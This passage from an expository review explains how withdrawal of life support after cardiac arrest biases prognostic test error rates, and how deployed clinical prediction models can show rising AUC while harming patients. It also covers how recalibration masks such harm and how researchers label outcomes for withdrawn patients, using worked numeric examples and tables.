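Sandroni and colleagues had put the false alarm rate for absent pupil reflexes at 0% three days after the arrest. Withdrawal could explain much of the difference, although the German numbers are small and Goetze and colleagues think checking the reflexes by hand may have added errors. One patient had two unfavorable signs in the first week, absent reflexes and a poor EEG, but both had gone by the second week and the patient recovered well.

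The study can't settle the dispute about the nerve test. Only 2 of the 45 patients tested in the first week had no response, and with 16 recoveries the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. Early withdrawal of treatment had removed most of the patients who could have shown whether the test was wrong. Among the patients the researchers excluded for this reason, 48% of those tested had no response.

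### What studies report about withdrawal

Readers could allow for some of this bias if studies reported how often doctors withdrew treatment and whether they knew the test results. Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors Contributing to...*, examined 221 studies published through 2022. About half (109) mentioned the bias, and 43 also reported a strategy to reduce it.

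Only 27 studies reported a withdrawal rate. In 13 of these, withdrawal took place within a week of the cardiac arrest, and 15 named an expected poor neurological outcome as the most common reason. Just one study reported excluding the test under investigation from the forecasts that informed withdrawal.

The review found some form of blinding in 122 studies (55%), but that figure overstates the protection against bias. Hiding test results from the person who assesses patients at six months prevents a biased assessment of survivors. It does not prevent deaths that occur because the treating doctor saw the result. Only 25 studies (11%) reported blinding the treatment team, almost the same share as Sandroni and colleagues found in 2014. The two reviews probably share many studies, so comparing them is a weak test of whether practice has improved.

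Poor reporting doesn't prove that a study's error rate is wrong. Seven studies reported that local culture or the study protocol ruled out withdrawal, so their results should be much less vulnerable to this bias. For most of the others, a reader can't tell which row of the worked example applies.

### Whether one-sided feedback makes doctors more pessimistic

Doctors find out when they were too optimistic about a patient, but not when they withdrew treatment from someone who could have recovered, and this favors withdrawal. Mertens and colleagues add that people often give more weight to avoiding a great harm than to gaining an equal or larger benefit, which also favors withdrawal.

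The worked example shows how this could escalate. Among the 700 unmarked patients, 300 do badly despite treatment. Suppose doctors try to prevent such cases by lowering the threshold and marking another 100 patients, of whom 60 would do badly with continued treatment and 40 would recover. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone marked, poor outcomes after continued treatment fall from 300 to 240 and the measured false positive rate stays at zero, so the change looks like an improvement. The harm is visible only in total recoveries, which fall from 400 to 360. A hospital might notice that fall by comparing itself with similar hospitals, but no individual patient's record would reveal a mistake.

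This drift happens only if doctors respond to visible failures by withdrawing treatment more readily, and they don't have to. A doctor who tracks how often patients with a 40% forecast recover gets useful feedback on everyone she treats but none on the patients she doesn't, so a mistaken belief about the untreated patients can persist without growing. Mertens and colleagues say only that the imbalance "may incline" clinicians toward pessimistic forecasts. The pessimism that Boeck and colleagues found at five hospitals is consistent with that concern, but it doesn't show that the staff had become more pessimistic over time.

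Official advice has become more cautious. According to Sandroni and colleagues, an American guideline from 2006 treated an NSE level above 33 micrograms per liter in the first three days as a reliable sign of a poor outcome. Later studies found patients who regained consciousness with levels between 65 and 85. The 2006 guideline also accepted a very weak response to pain on day three, but this sign was later found in 27% of the patients who recovered in studies without cooling treatment. These corrections were possible because some patients stayed on treatment despite the signs. However, the early withdrawals in Pittsburgh showed that cautious guidelines don't always lead to cautious practice.

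Meeting survivors doesn't necessarily make doctors pessimistic. *Experience in Rehabilitation Medicine Affects Prognosis and End-of-Life Decision-Making of Neurologists* reports a survey of 70 neurologists about a hypothetical patient with a large brainstem stroke. Of those who had worked in rehabilitation, 31.8% chose to continue treatment, compared with 8.7% of the others. Fewer than 15% of the invited neurologists responded, and rehabilitation may attract doctors who are already more hopeful.

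## How a model's accuracy score can rise while its use harms patients

Acting on a model's forecasts can distort its measured discrimination and calibration, just as withdrawal distorts the measured error rate of a yes-or-no test. A model's AUC can even rise because its use worsened some patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used a deliberately simple setting to work out when this happens.

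The model uses one binary fact about each patient, such as whether a tumor grows fast or slowly. The treatment and the outcome are also binary. Before they had the model, doctors ignored this fact and treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The threshold lies between the predictions for the two groups, so treatment changes for exactly one of them. The mix of patients stays the same.

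The predicted outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack, so the rule may favor patients with a good outlook or those at high risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if a group's average outcome is worse under the new rule than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This differs from the usual meaning of the term because a model that helps patients can also meet this definition.

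### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical center has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients expected to live longer, for whom the side effects seem justifiable. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But it was helping these patients, because fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

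Suppose 100 patients have slow tumors and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumors, 60 survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumors, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The model learned from records of treated patients, so it predicts 60% survival for slow tumors and 40% for fast ones. The center sets its threshold at 50%.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow tumors: alive, dead | Fast tumors: alive, dead | Overall survival | AUC |
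|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (old policy) | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumors (new rule) | 60, 40 | 20, 80 | 40% | 0.71 |
| Only fast tumors | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 50% | 0.60 |

The AUC counts a tie between two patients as half a correct ranking. With only two groups, it therefore equals the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumors and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast tumors. Under the old policy, both shares are 60/100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new rule, they are 60/80 (0.75) and 80/120 (0.67), so the AUC is 0.71.

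The new rule causes 20 more deaths, yet the model's accuracy score rises. The model's predictions of survival with treatment were exactly right for treated patients, but the center used them as if they measured how much of each patient's chance of survival was due to the treatment.

The center should have chosen the policy in the last row of the table, which treats only fast tumors. It saves as many lives as treating everyone and spares 100 people the side effects. Its AUC is 0.60, so a center that compared the two restricted policies by AUC would choose the harmful one.

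### The same rise in AUC can mean harm or benefit

With two groups, the AUC rises if the outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher prediction, or less common in the group with the lower one. In the proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues, only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the change in that group's outcome rate determines whether the AUC rises or falls, regardless of how well the model performed on the old data. A high AUC in a validation study therefore gives no assurance that using the model will help.

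AUC can also rise when patient outcomes improve. Suppose a hospital has never offered a certain treatment, and survival is 60% in one group of 100 patients and 40% in another. It starts treating the first group, whose survival rises to 80%. Overall survival improves from 50% to 60%, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, the same change as when the cancer center's new rule caused 20 additional deaths.

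Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight cases, which fit into four rows.

| Predicted outcome | Old policy | Whose treatment changes | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Treat everyone | Patients with a poor outlook lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Treat no one | Patients with a good outlook gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
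| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

Withdrawal of life support most resembles the first row, since patients start on treatment and those with a poor forecast lose it. If life support improves survival in that group at all, withdrawing it must raise the AUC of a model that predicts survival. The AUC also can't fall when doctors reserve any other treatment for patients with a good outlook, provided the treatment harms neither them nor patients with a poor outlook. Good discrimination after deployment therefore isn't evidence that the policy is sound.

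"Harm" in this table refers only to the predicted outcome. If that outcome is survival, stopping life support counts as harm even for patients who would have survived only in a condition they had refused in advance. If the outcome is good recovery, stopping treatment for a group with no chance of good recovery counts as neither harm nor benefit. The developers' choice of outcome therefore partly determines what the evaluation can detect.

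To see whether harmful cases require unusual conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of baseline risk and treatment effect. Even among treatments that help on average, they found cases at ordinary treatment effects in which using the model did harm and its AUC rose. In some, the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the radiotherapy example. They offer the table for judging afterwards whether a model that hospitals adopted without proper testing may have done harm, and don't recommend using it to approve new models.

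### Models that look worse because they work

The last row of the table includes the opposite problem, in which a model's accuracy score falls because its use helps patients. Suppose 100 patients on a ward have a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and another 100 have a 20% risk. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.62. The ward starts treating the high-risk group early, which cuts that group's risk to 20% and prevents 20 cases. Both groups now have the same rate of shock, so the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than guessing. If treatment had cut the risk to 10%, it would have prevented 30 cases, but the AUC would have been 0.40, worse than guessing.

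Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how this would look to doctors. A model predicts low blood pressure within six hours, the staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop, so the prediction looks like a false alarm. If doctors lose trust in the model and stop using it, their patients lose its benefit.

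In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described such models as "victims of their own success" and proposed including the treatments in the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed* that this isn't enough, because developers must also work out what would have happened without the treatment. For an alarm meant to prompt treatment, the useful prediction is the patient's risk if nobody intervenes.

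Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so in a simple regression, treatment can appear to raise the risk it actually lowers. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that adding treatment as an ordinary input can therefore make a model's predictions fit the recorded outcomes even less well.

They also measured how misleading the AUC can become. They took a published model based on electronic health records and simulated clinicians treating more of the patients it flagged and the treatment working more often. The AUC dropped substantially, although the model hadn't changed.

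Their proposed correction estimates how many bad outcomes the model prevented. They multiply the average effect of treatment among treated patients by the share treated, and compare the result before and after deployment. They use the difference to estimate how common the outcome would have been without the model, and then use that rate to estimate the model's true accuracy. In their simulations, the corrected scores closely followed the true ones.

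The correction requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which may exist for a drug tested in trials. For life support after brain injury, it would require knowing how many of the patients whose life support was withdrawn would have recovered with continued treatment. The matched studies of withdrawal produced conflicting estimates of that number. The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that only the model's alerts influence clinicians. Neither assumption would hold for a coma patient whom doctors repeatedly reassess.

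### What calibration reveals

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check reveals the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumors will survive, but under the new rule only 20% do.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after doctors start acting on it, then its use has not changed the predicted outcome in either group. The argument is short:

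1. The two groups have different predictions, so calibration on the old data means that each group's prediction equals its outcome rate under the old policy.
2. Calibration after deployment means that the same prediction also equals the group's outcome rate under the new rule. The old and new rates must therefore be equal.
3. Write treatment as 1 and no treatment as 0. The new rate minus the old rate equals (new treatment − old treatment) × (rate if treated − rate if untreated).
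4. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So either the group's treatment didn't change, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome in that group.

They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes too far, because stopping an ineffective treatment can be useful. Suppose the cancer center's model predicts death instead of survival, and the center treats patients whose risk is above 50%. The model predicts a 60% risk for patients with fast tumors and 40% for those with slow ones, so the center treats only the patients with fast tumors. Survival doesn't change, the model remains perfectly calibrated, and 100 patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that would not have helped them.

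Similarly, a coma patient like Avery would have had a poor outcome with or without life support. Withdrawing it does not change the calibration of a model that predicts poor outcomes, but it matters a great deal to the family.

Steady calibration doesn't show that the old policy was good either. If doctors had always withdrawn treatment from the patients the model now marks as hopeless, introducing the model would change nothing. Its AUC and calibration would hold steady, and the false positives would stay hidden.

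When calibration fails, the direction of the error shows whether the new rule helped or harmed patients. In this simple setting, each prediction equals the outcome rate under the old policy, so the gap between prediction and outcome is the effect of the new rule. The rule harmed patients with fast tumors, whose survival was 20 points lower than predicted. Septic shock in the high-risk group was 20 points less common than predicted because the alarm prevented cases, as intended.

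*Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that calibration error over time should be a primary unit of clinical risk. Tracking it would help reveal that something had changed, but the size of the error alone would not distinguish the ward that prevented 20 cases of shock from the center that lost 20 patients. The direction of the error is informative only if nothing else has changed. A 20-point gap could also appear because the hospital started admitting sicker patients, or because the model was too optimistic from the start.

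### How recalibration removes the warning

Hospitals usually treat a calibration gap as a fault in the model and adjust its predictions to fit recent outcomes. This is reasonable when patients or standards of care have changed, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports growing recognition that models need regular updates. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) says models are commonly recalibrated on a fixed schedule. It also describes an alternative its researchers developed, which continuously compares predictions with outcomes and selects data for the update.

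A system of this kind could quickly detect the gap at the cancer center. But if the center responds with a routine update, the prediction for fast tumors changes from 40% to 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated again, its AUC is still 0.71, and patients with fast tumors are even further below the threshold for treatment. The monitor no longer detects a gap, although 20 more of every 100 such patients die than before the model was introduced. Someone would have to check the survival figures from that earlier period to find the harm.

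Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on old records predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. Once enough similar patients have died without ECMO, retraining lowers the prediction to 0%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how retraining can make a narrow miss look like a hopeless case. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it.

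Recalibration can also remove the benefit of a good model. Suppose the ward in the septic shock example treats anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. Early treatment has reduced shock in the high-risk group to 20%, so an update lowers that group's prediction from 40% to 20%. The ward stops treating them, and the 20 cases that treatment had been preventing occur again. Sperrin and colleagues warn of this error, in which high-risk patients appear to be at low risk because doctors successfully treated similar patients in the past. Further retraining can repeat the cycle.

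Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to focus on whom doctors treat and how patients fare, preferably through a randomized trial of the model's use. They point out that regulators' monitoring plans still center mostly on predictive performance.

### More groups and mixed treatment policies

Real models use many facts about a patient, and the table of eight cases can fail with as few as three groups. Suppose a center treats 400 patients, and 70 of 100 survive in the first group, 50 of 100 in the second, and 80 of 200 in the third. The center then limits treatment to patients with a predicted survival above 60%, so the second and third groups no longer receive it. Survival in the third group stays the same because the treatment had not helped those patients, but the number of survivors in the second group falls from 50 to 10.

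Overall survival drops from 50% to 40%, and this time the AUC drops too, from 0.63 to 0.58, because patients in the second group now do worse than those in the third, whom the model ranks lower. According to the first row of the table, a falling AUC in this situation means the policy helped. The table therefore can't be used as a general test for harm, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with more complex inputs to future work. The three-group example still supports their broader claim that the AUC can't show whether patients benefited.

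The other major simplification is the assumption that doctors used to treat everyone or no one. In practice, they treat some patients and not others, often because of their own forecasts. Suppose the cancer center's doctors were already withholding radiotherapy from a random 90 of every 100 patients with fast tumors before they had a model. About 22% of all patients with fast tumors survived, and a model trained on those records would predict 22%. If the center now stops treating the other ten, survival falls to 20%. The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.71, and calibration is off by only two points.

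Someone monitoring the model would probably ignore such small changes, even though 40% of this group would survive if everyone received radiotherapy. The theorem's definition attributes only 2 of the 20 avoidable deaths to the model, because the old policy had already caused the other 18. Coma care is closer to this example than to the original one, since doctors were withdrawing treatment based on poor forecasts long before any model was involved.

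### Reactions and later work

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* collected comments from six experts when the paper appeared in April 2025. One of them, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science, gave an example without a strict threshold. A hospital uses a tool to predict recovery from knee replacement and gives scarce intensive rehabilitation first to the patients with the best predicted results. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and less encouragement, so they recover more slowly, and the tool looks accurate. A small reduction in care for many patients could therefore make predictions self-fulfilling, just as denying treatment altogether could.

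Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, agreed that good predictive performance isn't enough to justify deployment, but said that such models were not yet widely used in Britain's National Health Service. Simpson considered the problem less acute for diagnostic tools, which were more common there. Simpson also said that models with good performance and calibration could lead to worse outcomes. This can happen when a model was calibrated before deployment, like the one at the cancer center. In the theorem's simple setting, it can't happen if the model stays calibrated after deployment.

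Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, called for human oversight, but whether this would help depends on what the overseer knows. A cancer specialist who knew that fast-growing tumors respond well to radiotherapy could have objected to the new rule before it took effect, while a reviewer who saw only the model's scores would have found an improvement.

Later research has looked for better ways to evaluate models whose use affects outcomes. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) considers trials that randomly assign patients to an intervention. Including the treated patients when calculating a model's AUC provides more data but biases the score, which can lead researchers to select the wrong model. The paper's method reweights the treated patients to represent what would have happened without the intervention. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026)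 finds that choosing the model with the best AUC doesn't necessarily produce the most effective program, even when developers measure accuracy correctly. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond medicine, describing deployed automated prediction systems as policy interventions.

A trial of one model also doesn't show what will happen when its developers replace it with a new version. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the earlier trial to calculate a best and worst case for the new model. In a simulation of bail decisions with outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the method narrowed the gap between the best and worst possible average outcomes from 0.70 to 0.33.

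To do this, they assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions don't influence the true answer. Both assumptions are plausible when a model helps a radiologist find pneumonia, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the model predicts. Neither assumption is safe for a survival forecast that leads doctors to stop treatment.

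## How models are trained when withdrawal has decided some of the outcomes

The cancer center in the radiotherapy example trained its model on records from a time when it treated everyone, so the model's survival predictions were correct for treated patients. Developers of models for coma patients rarely have such records. They train a model on data from past patients, each with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. Here the label should be whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment (Y1), but nobody knows this for patients who died after withdrawal.

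The unknown labels can make up most of the data. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 cardiac arrest patients at one American medical center. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 1,650 of them (62%), which left 1,026 with a known outcome. Developers have to decide how to handle the 1,650 when they train a model, and every option assumes something about how those patients would have fared if treatment had continued.

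### Counting, dropping and weighting

Suppose 100 patients have moderate brain injuries and 100 have severe ones. With continued treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would recover. Doctors withdraw treatment from 20 of the moderate patients and 80 of the severe ones. Within each group, their choice has nothing to do with who would have recovered.

| | Moderate injury | Severe injury | All patients |
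|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with treatment | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% |
| Stay on treatment and recover | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| Estimate if withdrawn patients count as poor outcomes | 48% | 4% | 26% |
| Estimate if researchers drop withdrawn patients | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Estimate with weighting | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The simplest option is to count every patient whose treatment was withdrawn as having a poor outcome, which assumes the doctors were right about all of them. A model trained this way would give severe patients a 4% chance of recovery when the true figure is 20%. Schoeffer and colleagues call this approach ubiquitous in biomedical research. They also point out that it is contradictory, because there would be little reason to build a model to improve doctors' decisions if those decisions were already perfect.

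Dropping the withdrawn patients assumes that the remaining patients are typical of the whole group. They aren't in the example, where 80 of the 100 patients who stay on treatment have moderate injuries, so the overall estimate is too high.

Inverse probability weighting uses the same remaining patients but counts some of them more heavily. Researchers estimate each patient's chance of staying on treatment, which is 1 minus the propensity score for withdrawal, and weight the patient by 1 divided by that chance. Moderate patients had an 80% chance of staying, so each counts as 1.25 patients. Severe patients had a 20% chance, so each counts as 5. The 48 recoveries among moderate patients then count as 60, and the 4 among severe patients count as 20. This gives 80 recoveries among 200 patients, which is the true rate.

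Weighting works only if some patients of every kind stayed on treatment. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 100 severe patients, no weight could have made up for their absence. Even with 20 still on treatment, two extra recoveries by chance would raise the overall estimate from 40% to 45%.

It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded traits, withdrawal is unrelated to the chance of recovery. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though doctors make the decision deliberately. Suppose the doctors noticed hopeful signs that nobody recorded, and so kept treating 10, rather than 4, of the 20 severe patients who would recover. The weighted estimate would then be 55%. Schoeffer and colleagues say that both assumptions fail in their data. Some patients had such bad test results that doctors almost never continued treatment, and what families told the doctors influenced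 decisions but was not recorded in the dataset.

Weighting may matter less for a model that predicts individual outcomes than for an estimate of the overall average. In the example, dropping patients gave the wrong average but the right rate within each group, so a model given the severity of each injury would still learn correct predictions. A model without that information would predict 52% for everyone, and weighting would lower this to 40%.

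### A simulation with known answers

Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025), in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, compared the three methods on simulated patients, whose outcomes with continued treatment are known by design. They generated 10,000 datasets of 500 patients each, basing the patients' traits on published data from TRACK-TBI, the American study of traumatic brain injury. Seven traits affected recovery equally. They treated six as recorded, including age, best movement response on the day of injury, and damage visible on a CT scan. The seventh stood for anything the records leave out.

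The true rate of good outcomes, defined as at least partial independence after six months, was always 27.5%. Only the way doctors chose patients for withdrawal changed.

| How doctors choose patients for withdrawal | Drop them | Count them as poor | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would have done badly anyway | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| By age | 30.0% | 22.4% | 27.5% |
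| By the six recorded traits | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| By the unrecorded trait | 30.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| By all seven traits | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

When withdrawal depends on recorded traits, only weighting gives the right answer. Including recorded traits that had no influence on withdrawal did not worsen the results, as the row for age shows, so Healy and colleagues advise researchers to collect as many patient characteristics as possible.

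Weighting fails badly when doctors withdraw treatment only from patients who would have had poor outcomes anyway. It assumes that these patients would have done as well as similar patients who stayed on treatment, which implies that some would have recovered well when none would have. Counting them all as poor outcomes is correct in this scenario. Healy and colleagues consider the scenario unlikely after traumatic brain injury. It is much closer to the truth for cardiac arrest patients with two unfavorable signs, since no such patient in the Korean and Italian groups recovered well. The best label may therefore differ between patients in the same dataset.

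In the last two rows, an unrecorded trait influences withdrawal and every method gives a wrong answer. Weighting is off by only about one percentage point, but the error is that small because of the simulation's settings. Healy and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the errors, because they had to choose how strongly each trait affected withdrawal and recovery. Doctors also withdrew treatment from only about a quarter of the simulated patients. The error was much larger in the earlier example of unrecorded brain swelling, where doctors withdrew treatment from half.

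### Reporting a range

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by reporting bounds. The lower bound is the recovery rate if no withdrawn patient would have recovered, and the upper bound is the rate if all of them would have. The bounds are 26% and 76% for the 200 patients in the first example, and about 25% and 50% for the simulated patients whose withdrawal depended on the six recorded traits.

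The gap between the bounds equals the share of patients whose treatment doctors withdrew. For the 2,676 cardiac arrest patients, it would be 62 percentage points. A range that wide would accurately reflect the uncertainty but wouldn't help a family much.

We can narrow the range by assuming that withdrawn patients would have done no better than treated patients with the same recorded traits. The weighted estimate then becomes the upper bound, and the estimate that counts withdrawn patients as having poor outcomes is the lower bound. In every row of the simulation, the true rate lies between these two estimates, allowing for rounding. When withdrawal followed the six recorded traits, the narrower range is 24.8% to 27.6%.

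The assumption is reasonable if doctors withdraw treatment because they see bad signs that the records omit. It can fail when timing matters, because patients whose treatment stops late have already outlived some of the treated patients.

### Censoring at withdrawal

Survival analysis is the statistics of how long it takes until something happens. It can use a patient's data for as long as doctors observe them and then mark the final outcome as unknown, which statisticians call censoring.

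Suppose 100 coma patients have identical records on admission. Ten wake by day three. Doctors then withdraw treatment from 45 of the 90 still in a coma, and 9 of the other 45 wake later. If the 45 patients whose treatment was withdrawn count as failures to wake, the estimated chance of waking is 19%. Dropping them gives 19 of 55, or 35%, which is too high because all the early wakers remain in the data while half of the patients with longer comas are removed. Censoring uses data from those 45 patients only up to day three. It combines the 10% who woke early with a 20% chance of waking (9 of 45) for the other 90%, which gives 28%.

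Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*. Their study included 1,254 patients at medical centers in Pittsburgh and Alabama, and 29% of the patients woke. They trained a Cox model, a standard model for survival analysis, to predict time to waking from information available soon after arrival, including examinations, brain scans and EEG. They censored patients when life support was withdrawn because of an expected poor neurological outcome. The model had an AUC of 0.93 in Pittsburgh, where they developed it, and 0.83 in Alabama.

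The researchers also trained a yes-or-no model (a logistic regression) that treated failure to wake after withdrawal as a real outcome. A third model estimated each patient's chance of withdrawal. When that chance was high, the yes-or-no model systematically predicted worse outcomes than the Cox model, as we would expect if the yes-or-no model had partly learned to predict the doctors' decisions.

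The comparison can't show which model was right about these patients, because nobody observed whether they would have woken. Elmer and colleagues also had to rescale the two sets of predictions to compare them, so the result shows the direction of the difference but not how many percentage points more pessimistic the labels made the predictions.

Censoring assumes that, had treatment continued, withdrawn patients would have woken at the same rate as patients with the same recorded traits who were still in a coma and on treatment. In the example, that rate was 20%. If the doctors had picked out the 45 patients with the worst prospects, 20% would be too high, and so would the overall estimate of 28%. Censoring handles the timing of withdrawal better than dropping patients does, but unrecorded reasons for withdrawal can bias its estimates, as they can with weighting.

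Deaths from other causes need separate handling. A patient who dies of a second cardiac arrest despite full treatment will not wake, so a model that censored such deaths would overestimate the chance of waking.

### Ten models that agree until it matters

Researchers can also ask experts to supply the missing labels. Schoeffer and colleagues used the judgments of the 38 experts whom Elmer and colleagues had recruited to review deaths in Pittsburgh, with three experts' estimates for each of 1,428 patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Using these estimates as labels assumes that experts can recognize who would have recovered.

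Experts often disagree, so the researchers also had to decide how to combine their answers. Averaging the answers hides the disagreement. Using the most hopeful answer assumes that the most hopeful expert is always right. Keeping only the patients on whom the experts agree assumes that experts are right when they agree.

Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the withdrawn patients. They tested the models on patients with known outcomes, then compared their predictions for the withdrawn patients. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold for deciding about withdrawal, so the table shows how many withdrawn patients eight of the models placed at or below that threshold.

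| How the model handled withdrawn patients | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as poor outcomes | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Dropped them | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Dropped them and weighted the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar treated patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
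| Used the experts only when all three said 1% or less, and dropped the others | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Did the same and added weighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The models have almost identical AUCs but would support very different decisions. For 323 of the 1,650 withdrawn patients (19.6%), at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

Some of this disagreement comes from details of the method. The researchers converted each expert's rating to the top of its range, so "1% to 5%" became 5%, which raised the expert-based predictions. Copying the outcome of a single similar patient is also a crude way to fill in a label. But the two most common approaches use neither step and still disagree. The model that counted withdrawn patients as poor outcomes gave a chance of 1% or less to 111 patients for whom the model that excluded withdrawn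 patients predicted more than 10%, and the reverse never happened.

By contrast, dropping patients and weighting produced no conflicts of this size. This fits the earlier example, in which a model given the severity of the injury learned the same predictions with either method. Their agreement doesn't show that either method is right, because an unrecorded reason for withdrawal would bias both.

The models differed in how optimistic they were overall, and they also ranked patients differently. Seventy-four patients whose treatment was withdrawn were in the top third for likely recovery according to one model and in the bottom third according to another. Recalibration might remove the difference in optimism but not the difference in ranking, and nobody knows the true recovery rate to calibrate the models to.

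Schoeffer and colleagues call this problem label indeterminacy: there are several defensible ways to fill in the missing labels and no principled way to choose among them. An ordinary test score can't settle the choice, because it covers only patients with known outcomes, and the models' predictions agree for those patients. Testing the models on withdrawn patients too would require labels for them, and the choice of labels would largely determine which model scored best. In the first example, if a test counted withdrawn patients as poor outcomes, a model that predicted 48% for moderate injuries and 4% for severe ones would look perfectly calibrated, while a model with the correct predictions of 60% and 20% would look far too optimistic.

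One recommendation is that developers report how they constructed the labels, why they chose that method and which assumptions they could not check. They should also compare the predictions of alternative models for patients whose treatment was withdrawn. If the predictions differ widely, doctors should know that the forecast depends on an arbitrary choice. Another suggestion is to predict something researchers can observe, such as how experts judged similar cases. The Amsterdam system predicts doctors' treatment choices, so it would also reproduce any mistaken belief those doctors shared.

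### How current coma models label withdrawn patients

Developers are now building these models for use at the bedside. *DeepCRI* (2026) describes a system that reads a patient's EEG and updates its forecast throughout the first 36 hours after cardiac arrest, half the wait that European guidelines recommend. In an internal test with 219 patients, it identified about half of those who had a poor outcome and misclassified none of those who had a good one. As in older studies of single tests, withdrawal may have hidden some false positives.

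In *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on EEGs from Pittsburgh. Each of the 1,231 patients in their dataset is labelled 1 if they eventually woke in intensive care and 0 otherwise. The paper describes no separate handling of patients whose life support was withdrawn, so those who died without waking count as failures to wake. The 2023 study found that this kind of label was associated with greater pessimism. Jonathan Elmer, who led that study, also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

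Zhou and colleagues carefully addressed a different source of false confidence, which was using the same patients in both stages of training. When they did this, the model's results on validation data looked nearly flawless, but on 500 new patients it identified only 32% of those who didn't wake, at a threshold meant to misclassify at most 1% of those who did. Using different patients for each stage raised this to 62%. Testing on new patients revealed the problem with reusing patients, but it can't reveal errors in how patients are labeled, because the researchers labeled the new patients in the same way.

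A threshold that wrongly marks 1% of the patients who woke is also based on very few people. Roughly a quarter of the patients in the dataset woke, so 1% of the test-group patients who woke is one or two people.

*Toward a Universal Map of EEG* (Krumm, Kranz et al., 2025) uses outcome labels for only part of the training. A neural network first learns to arrange short EEG segments on a map of 11 known patterns, such as wakefulness, stages of sleep and seizures. Withdrawal doesn't affect those labels. A simpler classifier then predicts a coma patient's outcome from the time the patient's EEG spends near each pattern. It reached an AUC of 0.86 in 576 cardiac arrest patients.

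That second step compares patients who recovered well with patients who died, and has no separate category for death after withdrawal. It also leaves out survivors with severe disability, whose poor outcomes are among the most trustworthy because doctors observed them after continued treatment. The only poor outcomes left are deaths, which are the least trustworthy.

Pelentritou, Gruaz and Iten (2026), in *High density EEG and deep learning outcome prediction*, label an outcome as favorable if the patient's best level of function was good. The advantage is that someone who wakes, recovers and later dies of another illness still counts as a recovery. But this doesn't solve the problem for patients who die in a coma after withdrawal, because their best observed level of function is still poor.

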